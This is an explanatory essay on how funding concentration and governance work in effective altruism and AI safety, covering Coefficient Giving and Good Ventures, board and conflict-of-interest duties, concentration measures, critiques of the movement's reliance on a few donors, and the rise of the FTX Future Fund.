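# Funding concentration and governance in effective altruism and AI safety

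## What the movements are and how their funding and governance work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. AI safety organisations, which include non-profits, academic groups and some companies, work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to do mass harm. The AI safety field developed partly within EA. A few very rich donors have paid for much of the work in both, and a small, overlapping group of people has run it.

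William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to start the movement, proposed a definition of effective altruism that Giving Compass reproduces. It covers both research into how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, counting everyone's welfare equally, and the use of those findings to improve the world. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction by the movement's supporters, gives five examples of the work that has followed: preventing pandemics, supplying basic medicine in poor countries, AI alignment research, ending factory farming and improving the decisions of powerful institutions.

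The case for funding medicine in poor countries rests on the cost of saving a life. Governments in rich countries will typically spend more than $1 million to save one. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. There is no comparable figure for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values even when they are more capable than people. The argument for working on alignment is that the stakes are very large and that only a few thousand researchers work on it, by the same introduction's count, compared with hundreds of thousands or more people who make AI more powerful. Choosing between two alignment projects takes far more judgement than comparing bednets with vaccines, so it matters more who chooses.

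The two movements share people and money. *Effective altruism in depth* says people sympathetic to EA helped found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a movement's account of its own achievements, but the funding is consistent with it. Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in both movements, gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 out of more than $1 billion for all its causes, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main community-building body. Its managers closed it in August 2026, and a Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

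Effective altruism is a way of choosing among problems, and AI safety is one of those problems. A bednet charity has no stake in AI, and an engineer can work on AI safety for professional or national security reasons without any view on impartial altruism. Some AI safety funding comes from outside effective altruism. The funders Manifund lists include Schmidt Sciences (the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy) and a joint programme of two US government research agencies.

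### From donor to grantee

A donor is the person or organisation that provides the money, and a grantmaker is the one that decides which projects get it. When a rich person writes a cheque to a charity, that person is both, but in effective altruism and AI safety the two are usually different.

The main example is the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, dates from 2011 and supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving allocates. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, once worked mainly for Good Ventures and now supports several major donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us*.

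Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages of a typical grant. A staff member, called the grant investigator, identifies a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator studies the case, typically for one to three months, which takes the applicant around 20 hours. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks whether to give "conditional approval". The proposal goes to a funding body only after this approval. That body may be the Good Ventures Foundation, an outside charity such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or Coefficient's own grantmaking charity. It makes legal checks, formally approves the grant and pays it. Afterwards, the investigator checks in with the grantee, often every six months, and opens a new investigation if the grant comes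 up for renewal.

More than 99.5% of the grants with conditional approval have received funding, so in practice staff make the decision at the third stage, and the body that pays almost never overturns it. The donors may still have a say, because the figure leaves out every idea that staff dropped earlier, including any they dropped because they expected the donors to dislike it. The donors also help govern the organisation that recommends the grants. Tuna chairs the board of Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz is a member, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The other two members are Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, and GiveWell's Hassenfeld. Tuna also sits on GiveWell's board, and much of Coefficient's global health money has gone to charities that GiveWell recommends, as GiveWell discloses.

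One donor can also fund several grantmakers. Besides financing Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz gave $29.03 million of the $63.13 million in the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Manifund. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the fund's long-standing donor. When Lightcone Commons, a platform on which part-time evaluators advise several donors at once, opened in July 2026, its tentative list of donors included Moskovitz for about $5 million. Money can also pass through two grantmakers in succession. Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, and BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 mostly small grants of its own.

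An applicant who tried all four funders would face four different sets of evaluators, which helps because one may like a proposal that another turned down. But if Moskovitz lost his fortune or lost interest, all four would probably have less to give.

### What boards must do

Most organisations that make or receive grants in these movements are charities or non-profit companies, and the law puts a board in charge of them. In England and Wales, a charity's board members are called trustees, and the regulator, the Charity Commission, sets out their duties in *The essential trustee*. Trustees may leave daily work to a chief executive and staff, but they remain collectively responsible for it. They should therefore put the limits of delegated authority in writing, get regular reports, and make high-risk or unusual decisions themselves. They must protect the charity's assets, beneficiaries and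 reputation from undue risk, but they need not avoid all risk. They must also act only in the charity's interests, which do not include the personal interests of its funders. Directors of American non-profits owe broadly similar duties of care and loyalty.

A conflict of interest arises when a decision-maker's other loyalties or financial interests could bias a decision. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) gives an example from Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many EA projects. Two of its British trustees also had roles in the philanthropy of FTX, the crypto exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which gave the charity money. The other was an adviser to the FTX Future Fund, who was unpaid but still had two organizations to be loyal to. The Commission generally requires trustees to declare such a conflict and keep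 it from affecting the decision. A trustee who stands to benefit should leave the discussion, but one who has only a divided loyalty may stay if the other trustees can show that the risk is low.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that grant investigators often have close ties to the funders and grantees in their area. Investigators must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might be connected to their grants. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which ranges from telling the other approvers about the conflict to taking the investigator off the grant. The choice depends partly on whether a suitable replacement is available, which limits the options in a field where most of the specialists know each other.

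The regulator's guidance also advises charities, as good practice rather than a legal requirement, to avoid relying on a single source of income. A non-profit in a field with one dominant funder may find this hard to follow. GiveWell reports one limit on such reliance, which is that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support at 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses.

### Many projects inside one charity

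A new project can avoid setting up its own charity by joining a fiscal sponsor, a charity that extends its tax-exempt status, and often its administration, to projects without that status. Northeastern Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains how this works in the United States. In the comprehensive form, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the project's staff and owns its assets, and the sponsor's board has the final say on spending. The sponsor generally keeps 10–15% of donations as a fee. In a lighter form, the project runs as a separate organisation and generally handles its own legal and financial affairs, while the sponsor takes in donations and passes them on as grants.

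The comprehensive form of fiscal sponsorship saves a young project a lot of paperwork, but it also exposes the project to the legal and financial problems of the sponsor's other projects. Suppose a sponsor hosts ten projects, one of them accepts and spends a large donation, and the sponsor later has to return the money. Because that project is legally part of the sponsor, the claim falls on the sponsor, whose assets include what the other nine have raised. Conditions that donors attached to their gifts may shield some of that money, but a long dispute would still take up the time of the board, lawyers and finance staff that all ten projects share.

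Effective Ventures (EV) consists of two legally separate charities, one British and one American. Together they sponsored the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and others. According to *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF*, neither charity had a chief executive before FTX collapsed, and project heads reported directly to the boards. The collapse created legal and financial problems for both charities, regardless of which project had used FTX money. *EV updates* later announced EV's decision to turn its projects into independent legal entities.

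### Measuring concentration

Funding concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from, or is allocated by, a few sources. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of the total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to describe markets, takes account of every funder. For n funders with shares s₁ to sₙ, it is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

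The index squares each funder's share of the total, so larger shares count for more. It equals 1 when one funder provides all the money and 1/n when n funders give equal amounts.

Both of these describe a field. Dependence describes a grantee: it is the degree to which the grantee could not replace its main funder if that funder left. One rough way to put a number on it is:

dependence = (income lost − income that other funders would supply) ÷ budget

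In a hypothetical field, funders A, B, C and D give $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million a year. The largest share is 40%, and H, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Ten grantees spend $10 million each. Every funder might support every grantee in proportion to the funder's total giving, so that each grantee gets $4 million from A. Or each grantee might have a single funder, with A paying the whole budget of four of them. In either case, if A leaves, B, C and D can find an extra $8 million between them, which they divide equally among the grantees that lost money.

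| | Every funder supports every grantee | Each grantee has one funder |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share | 40% | 40% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Grantees that lose money when A leaves | 10 | 4 |
| Loss for each of them | $4 million | $10 million |
| Replacement for each of them | $0.8 million | $2 million |
| Dependence on A | 32% | 80% |

The field is short by $32 million in both cases. In the first, ten organisations shrink by about a third, while in the second, four of them probably close and the other six are unaffected. The largest share and the index are the same in both cases because neither measures which funder supports which organisation. Even four equal funders, the least concentrated arrangement possible with four (H = 0.25), would leave every grantee exposed to the loss of a single funder if each funder kept to its own speciality.

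The answer also depends on what one counts. If A and B are separate grantmakers that spend the same donor's money, the shares by donor are 70%, 20% and 10%, and H rises from 0.30 to 0.54. Real figures have this problem too. Manifund warns that its totals may count some money twice, because one listed grantmaker gives to another.

### The dispute

Critics say that concentration led the movements to neglect risk and escape accountability, because grantees had little reason to question their funders and the same few people sat on several boards. The forum post *Bad omens in current EA governance*, whose author corrected significant errors in it but stood by the main point, objected that 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other organisations were not independent of each other, because the board of Effective Ventures could influence them all. Defenders reply that a few well-informed funders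 could move quickly and build up expertise that scattered donors would have lacked. They add that FTX was a fraud that outsiders, including professional investors, also missed. Both sides can cite the British regulator, the Charity Commission. Effective Ventures (2024) stressed its finding of no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money. The Commission also found that, until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, the charity had not required trustees to disclose potential conflicts when they joined the board. In the regulator's view, this gap had caused no problem in practice but had exposed the charity to risk.

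## 2007 to 2021: one main donor and its first critics

In 2006 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. They and several colleagues tried to find out which charities got results, and discovered that the data often did not exist. The two men founded GiveWell the next year with about $300,000 from members of that group, who became its directors. Late in 2007 the two founders promoted GiveWell on blogs and forums under false identities, asking where to find good advice on giving and then recommending GiveWell in reply. The board investigated, fined each of them $5,000 and demoted Karnofsky from executive director to programme director. The directors may have found it easier to discipline the founders because they had provided the early money themselves.

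*The Life You Can Save*, the philosopher Peter Singer's case for giving far more to the global poor, helped persuade Moskovitz and Tuna to give away most of their fortune. They set up Good Ventures in 2011 and began working with GiveWell, whose staff already did the kind of research they needed. The two organisations looked beyond proven health charities to causes such as criminal justice, scientific research and AI risk, first as GiveWell Labs and from 2014 as the Open Philanthropy Project. The Project's leaders planned to make it a separate organisation in 2016, but this took longer than they expected, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, and they completed the separation in 2017. By then they expected to recommend at least $100 million of grants a year.

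In 2020, Good Ventures still had no employees of its own and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations. By then, a partnership that began between a young charity evaluator and a couple new to philanthropy had become the main channel for the movement's money.

### How much of the money came from one couple

Open Philanthropy's published grants totaled about $190 million for 2018 and $273 million for 2019. One rough estimate from 2020 put the movement's yearly funding at $380 million, with $250 million (about two thirds) from Open Philanthropy, $80 million from other donors through GiveWell, and $50 million from everyone else. More than 90% of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the couple supplied around 60% of the total. The figure for everyone else was the least certain, and the estimate's author had first guessed $80 million.

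Organisations that served the movement itself depended on the couple at least as heavily. The Centre for Effective Altruism got about two thirds of its income from Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities, a research group, got about 48%, and 80,000 Hours got about 66%. An outsider first calculated 90% for 80,000 Hours by dividing Open Philanthropy's latest grant by the year's budget. That was too high because part of the grant went into reserves and the charity's income was larger than its spending.

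Spending on AI safety was smaller, and the estimates were less precise. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Using Open Philanthropy's grants database, 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. In a later count of grants up to 2023, Open Philanthropy had given $307 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund under $8 million, part of which came from Open Philanthropy. Excluding FTX's short-lived fund, Open Philanthropy provided nearly nine tenths of the total. The count also omits AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and government spending through universities.

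Such a share is high but not unheard of. The Gates Foundation supplied half of all philanthropic money for international development from 2013 to 2015, according to the OECD. Defenders of the arrangement also cited a study by the consultancy Bridgespan of 144 American non-profits that had grown to at least $50 million in revenue, most of which had concentrated on one type of funding source, such as government contracts. The study is weaker support than it seems, because one type of source can include many separate payers and because Bridgespan looked only at organisations that had succeeded.

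### Why a few people should decide

Open Philanthropy's leaders defended leaving decisions to a few people. In an April 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both would prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder that cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. Karnofsky suspected that the best philanthropy resembles venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that choosing famous successes might bias the picture.

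If the best ideas look wrong to most people at first, a funder that waits for strong evidence or expert agreement will miss them. Karnofsky therefore wanted staff with deep knowledge of a field to back projects they could not fully justify in writing. He extended the argument to personal ties, because the people best able to judge a project were often friends of the people running it. He himself shared a house with others interested in effective altruism. He thought that barring friends from giving advice or seeking grants would lose too many good ideas. Open Philanthropy would instead tell decision-makers about such ties, look for opposing views and consult colleagues with no connection to the grantee. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about staff members' personal relationships with grantees, so outsiders could no longer check how well these safeguards worked.

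The same reasoning still guides the organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* warns that compromise among many people filters out distinctive ideas, and says that senior leaders often defer to the specialists in a cause. It cites as successes early grants to the protein designer David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and to campaigns that secured cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. It also lists disappointments, including gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved a life. The funder chose these examples from thousands of grants, so they show that large successes happen but not how often.

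Even if hits-based giving is right, it doesn't justify relying on one main donor, as the field did in 2020, because ten funders could each make decisions without a committee. Suppose a good but unusual proposal has a 20% chance of persuading any given grantmaker. With one grantmaker, its chance of funding is 20%. With five who judge independently, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Harmful proposals would also get five chances, which is the main reason to prefer fewer funders. Another is the cost of doing every investigation five times.

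### Dividing the money among worldviews

There is no agreed way to compare saving a child from malaria, keeping a hen out of a cage and slightly lowering the chance of human extinction. Open Philanthropy responded with worldview diversification, which Karnofsky (2016) described in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* as "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving over another. Spreading money this way avoids spending heavily on one cause after its best opportunities have gone. It also builds knowledge and staff in several causes, in case one later turns out to matter most.

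Karnofsky's estimates, taken alone, would have pushed most of the money one way. He imagined four developments that might reveal much better uses for it: a new view of the far future, a new view of animals, a large need in some cause such as AI risk, or something nobody had foreseen. If each had an independent 10% chance of turning up uses five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, the chance of at least one would be

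1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A dollar saved for later would then be worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times a dollar given to those charities now, even if it did no good otherwise. By this reasoning, Good Ventures should have stopped supporting them. Karnofsky still recommended giving them $50 million, about as much as at the end of the previous year. He did not trust such unstable estimates, and he wanted to spare grantees abrupt swings in funding. He also thought that someone with billions to give would fall short morally if they gave almost nothing to known ways of helping the poor.

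Open Philanthropy later planned to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants, instead of using a single benchmark. That way, if its leaders changed their minds about ethics and came to doubt, for example, that farm animals matter much, animal charities would not lose all their funding at once. But the same leaders decide which worldviews count as plausible and how big each bucket is. By one rough calculation, Karnofsky was responsible for 47% of the movement's giving in 2017, or $157 million, but this relied on a guess that he accounted for 60% of Open Philanthropy's decisions. With any plausible figure, though, one person's blind spots would have affected several causes at once.

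All the buckets also depended on the same fortune. In September 2020 some members of the movement worried about how much of its money was tied to Facebook's share price, while others replied that the company had survived every scandal so far. The shares were about 60% below their September 2020 price by late 2022, but more than double it by 2024. Charities that had to pay salaries in 2022 could not wait for the recovery as patient donors could.

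### What a large donor does to small ones

A dominant donor also changes what other donors' gifts achieve. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a post from December 2014, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to do so, they do best to support something else instead, so each has a reason to hide their intentions and wait. When one of the two is far richer and always fills the gap, the smaller donor's gift only saves the larger donor money.

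In 2015 GiveWell and Good Ventures considered three policies for a large donor giving alongside small ones. Under "funging" (from "fungible"), the large donor waits and fills whatever gap remains. Under "matching", it gives a dollar for every dollar from others. Under "splitting", it commits to a fixed share of the gap. Suppose a charity can use $10 million well and small donors plan to give $4 million.

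| Large donor's policy | Large donor gives | Gap left unfilled | Effect of an extra $1,000 from a small donor | Charity's total if small donors give only $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the rest | $6 million | none | $0 | $10 million |
| Match one for one | $4 million | $2 million | +$2,000 | $2 million |
| Pay half the gap | $5 million | $1 million | +$1,000 | $6 million |

Having the large donor fill whatever gap remains is best for the charity this year, but it gives small donors no reason to keep giving, and the charity may eventually be left with a single funder. Matching rewards small donors but lets their choices influence where the large donor's money goes. Splitting leaves some good work undone, but it lets the large donor honestly promise small donors that each gift will add to the total.

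GiveWell chose to split the funding between Good Ventures and individual donors. *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) recommended that Good Ventures give about $44.4 million, half of what was needed to fill all the gaps that clearly beat cash transfers to the very poor and suited individual donors. GiveWell chose this amount because it was larger than the $24.9 million needed to fill the most valuable gaps completely. The year before, GiveWell had used a similar compromise with a private donor who planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming programme. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in all, while the donor wanted it to raise closer to $8.3 million. SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million if GiveWell had counted the donor's gift against its own target, and $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season. GiveWell set the target halfway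 between these amounts, at $6.8 million, so that donors would not regret sharing their plans.

Splitting worked less well over several years. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), a post on the giving blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*, pointed out that if a gap carries over, part of a small gift still saves the large donor money. In the example above, an extra $1,000 this year reduces next year's gap by $1,000, so a large donor that pays half of that gap gives $500 less.

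How much this matters depends on what the large donor does with the money it saves. *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs* (2013), from the same blog, treats such a gift as a way of investing for later, since Good Ventures was saving most of its wealth until it knew more. A small donor who trusts Good Ventures therefore loses little, while one who disagrees with its priorities ends up funding them. Many people also give for reasons that the arithmetic leaves out. Open Philanthropy's notes on a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali (2016) mention research on the "warm glow" of contributing personally and on the wish to look generous. Such donors might keep giving even if their money changed nothing.

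In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman, who had once worked at GiveWell, argued that the policy misled the public. A foundation planning to give away around $10 billion had declined to fill the funding gaps of charities it publicly endorsed, and small donors naturally took the remaining gaps as a sign that money was scarce. He thought Open Philanthropy should fund the charities fully unless it expected to find better uses for its last dollar, in which case it should say so and stop funding them. Even if donors split the gap fairly, he thought, Good Ventures was so much richer than the others that its share should exceed 80%. He also reported that several people had held back from investigating a giving opportunity because they feared getting in Open Philanthropy's way, an effect that grant data do not show.

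Hoffman's dilemma is partly overstated. Karnofsky had already published his tentative guess that the last dollar would do more good, along with his reasons for continuing to give, and a funder unsure between two options can reasonably fund both. The complaint about public impressions is harder to dismiss, since few donors read long posts about the last dollar. From 2016, Good Ventures no longer tied its grants to the size of the charities' funding gaps and instead gave according to a budget it set with Open Philanthropy.

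### Was the movement vouching for itself?

In April 2017, Hoffman made a broader accusation in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He wrote that GiveWell had won trust by asking charities for evidence, and that this trust then became the reason to give the same people larger sums for projects that were harder to check. He compared this to a confidence game, in which promises of future results attract more and more investment, but added that such schemes do not require bad intentions.

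He began with GiveWell's own record. GiveWell reported how much money it had moved and how many people visited its website, which measure trust in GiveWell rather than lives saved. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, an early favourite that improved vaccine logistics in Mozambique, saved a life for about $1,000. The charity received over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell later came to doubt the original evidence, but it published no study of what the money had achieved and went on counting the $2 million in its total. In 2013 it had also suspended outside reviews of its work.

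Good Ventures then relied on Open Philanthropy to judge Open Philanthropy's grants, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. The last step in Hoffman's account was EA Funds, through which the Centre for Effective Altruism invited the public to let experts choose where their donations went. The managers of all four funds worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. One of them, Nick Beckstead, ran two of the funds, one of which was allowed to support the Centre, where he was a trustee. Small donors who might have acted as a check on the large donor were letting its staff choose for them.

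*Effective altruism is self-recommending* drew detailed replies on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One reader answered that GiveWell had earned trust by publishing its reasoning, which let anyone judge the quality of its decisions without waiting for results. The reader also saw little difference between recommending a charity and running a fund that gives to it, since in both cases donors defer to someone who knows more. The Centre had chosen the three managers partly because they knew which funding gaps Open Philanthropy would leave, and a Centre employee said that using them was a convenient way to test the idea and that they need not be permanent. Another reader suggested that concentrating decisions might make them better. Hoffman replied that in that case the movement's leaders should argue for concentration openly, which in his experience they seldom did.

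The sharpest exchange was over bednets. Hoffman complained that GiveWell had stopped tracking malaria rates where the Against Malaria Foundation handed out nets, because the data were poor. A critic replied that such figures could not show whether the nets worked, since malaria might rise after a distribution because of the weather, just as death rates can be higher among patients who take a good drug. The critic argued that randomised trials had already shown that nets work, so GiveWell needed to check whether people received and used them, which it did. Hoffman wanted the nets' effect on malaria tested again at full scale, given the sums involved.

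The critic had the stronger argument about nets because researchers outside GiveWell ran the trials, so a sceptic can test GiveWell's advice without trusting it. This limits how far GiveWell's reputation can support grants in other areas. Grants for AI safety had no such trials behind them. The evidence was largely the judgement of well-connected specialists, and donors had to take the most on trust there. A year after the essay, the EA Funds pages listed the grants and their sizes but no results. It was early to expect results from long-term projects, but the managers had not said publicly how anyone would eventually tell whether the grants had worked.

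### Shared values and fear of the funder

In 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* on the EA Forum. The post described a community that prized "value-aligned" members, meaning people who shared its methods, assumptions and habits as well as its aim of doing good. Such people trust each other and work together easily, but they also read the same authors, defer to the same few leaders and tend to make the same mistakes. Cremer thought the movement was selecting against people who would notice its errors, even though it needed them because it hoped to influence the next several centuries and admitted that it might be wrong about how.

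Funders had a practical reason to select people who agreed with them. When results will take decades to appear, a funder cannot base its grants on them and has to rely on the motives of the people it supports. This helps explain why agreement with the funder counted for more in AI safety than in bednets. It also means that the work with the weakest outside checks was the most likely to go to people who agreed with the funder.

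Cremer and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a similar criticism of a whole academic field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that research on human extinction had grown up around one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach. It combined the hope of transforming humanity through technology, the view that the best world contains the most total wellbeing, and the belief that the far future matters most. Few people hold all three, and Cremer and Kemp feared that scholars who did would recommend extreme measures, such as sweeping surveillance, on behalf of a public that had never agreed to the goal. They wanted researchers to study how people might die out separately from the ethics of why it would matter, borrow methods from established risk assessment, recruit more widely and give the public a say in policy.

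Cremer and Kemp's account of writing the paper attracted as much attention as its argument. In a forum post accompanying it, Cremer said that some people who read drafts had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She wrote that senior scholars had said privately that criticizing the movement's central figures might lead to a loss of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, and that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. They did not claim that any funder had threatened them, and said they did not know whether the fears were justified.

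Critics of the paper answered that it lumped together views that people hold separately. Someone can work on preventing pandemics or AI disasters purely for the sake of people alive today, without wanting to transform humanity. The critics also found some of its claims thinly argued, and a reader who thinks a paper is weak has an honest reason to advise against publishing it. Open Philanthropy had awarded Cremer's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, about £13.3 million in 2018, so it was helping to fund a critic's workplace. That is evidence against a policy of punishing dissent, but it also shows how much Cremer's colleagues stood to lose if they misjudged the funder's tolerance. Fear of a dominant funder can silence people even when the funder would not have minded, and nobody can know how many papers went unwritten as a result.

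### The democratic objection

Political theorists had been raising a more general concern about large gifts, which applies even when the donor is wise. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that big philanthropy is an exercise of power. The donor decides what counts as a public benefit, voters cannot remove the donor, and in the United States tax deductions shift part of the cost to other taxpayers. A foundation may also last forever and tell the public very little. Emma Saunders-Hastings argued in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even a gift that does a great deal of good can leave recipients subordinate to a donor who decides what is best for them and may withdraw at any time.

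Open Philanthropy was less open to some of these complaints than most foundations. Moskovitz and Tuna intended to spend nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes, and the organisation published most of its grants. Its old benchmark, cash transfers to the very poor, is among the least paternalistic forms of giving because recipients choose what to buy. AI safety grants are more vulnerable to the charge of paternalism. They aim to influence how governments and companies handle a technology that will affect everyone, but the people affected have no say in which grants are made.

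Reich still saw a role for foundations because they can pay for experiments that may take decades and usually fail, and the public can then adopt whatever works. He thought governments and companies were bad at this because governments must answer to voters at the next election and companies must earn a profit. Open Philanthropy gave almost the same reason for hits-based giving. Beth Breeze, a British scholar of philanthropy, added in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021) that blanket attacks on rich donors may reduce the amount they give. And when a gift is meant to help poor people abroad, animals or future generations, the voters of the donor's country are a bad stand-in for the recipients.

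Reich's defence works best when many foundations try different things and someone else decides which results to keep. With hundreds of funders, one foundation's mistake is one failed experiment among many. In 2020, one funder supplied most of the money for AI safety, and its staff also judged most of the results.

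## 2021 to 2022: the rise and collapse of FTX funding

The movement's second very large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, came from inside it. MacAskill met him when he was a physics student at MIT, in 2012 according to 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, or in 2013 according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. MacAskill persuaded him to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried became a trader at Jane Street. In autumn 2017 he started a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

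Alameda's founders planned to give half its profits to the movement's causes, and the movement's donors supplied its first capital. According to TIME, the former currency trader Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lent $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. In 2018, about half of Alameda's 30 employees left after a dispute over Bankman-Fried's conduct. He rebuilt the firm in Hong Kong and in spring 2019 opened FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies.

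By July 2021, investors valued FTX at $18 billion. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), co-founder Benjamin Todd added up the money that donors had committed to effective altruism but not yet given.

| Donors | Committed ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna (Good Ventures) | 22.5 | 49% |
| FTX founders and colleagues | 16.5 | 36% |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | 7% |
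| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | 4% |
| Pledge-takers and medium-sized donors | 1.8 | 4% |
| Total | 46.1 | 100% |

FTX made the movement's funding less concentrated by the usual measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.37 with FTX and 0.60 without it, counting each row as one donor. But the index measures only the size of each donor's share, and a stake in a two-year-old crypto exchange was much more likely to become worthless than a stake in Facebook. Todd warned at the time that the total could be off by $10 billion, that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a crash, and that the founders could not sell much of their stake without sinking the price. A single funding round that month had added nearly half of Bankman-Fried's estimated $16.2 billion.

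Very little of the committed money was available to grant. Todd estimated that the movement was giving about $420 million a year, around 1% of the committed total, and the FTX founders were then giving only millions.

### The Future Fund

That changed at the end of February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund opened with a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. It supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, preventing pandemics and effective altruism itself. Nick Beckstead, who had run two of the EA Funds, was chief executive. The rest of the team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, who was an unpaid adviser. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with large contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, and all four fortunes depended on the same two firms.

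The FTX Future Fund team wanted to find out how to give away large sums quickly, so they tried several methods at once. One was regranting, in which several people each get a budget to make grants on their own judgement. *The Future Fund's regranting program* explained that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities. The program began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, but otherwise presumed the regrantor was right. They usually answered within 72 hours, whereas an investigation at Open Philanthropy typically took months. The fund paid regrantors based on how much they granted and how good the grants seemed, and paid more if it later supported the same project itself.

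In one case, a regrantor read a Berkeley law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within a day, and the student accepted it instead of a law firm's job offer that was about to expire.

The fund also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and its staff chose some grants themselves. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million after four months.

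| How the fund found the project | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Staff's own choice | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Most grant decisions were decentralised, but the tenth of grants that staff chose accounted for 55% of the money. Regrantors had together spent less than a third of the $100 million set aside for them, and more than half of them had not yet made a grant.

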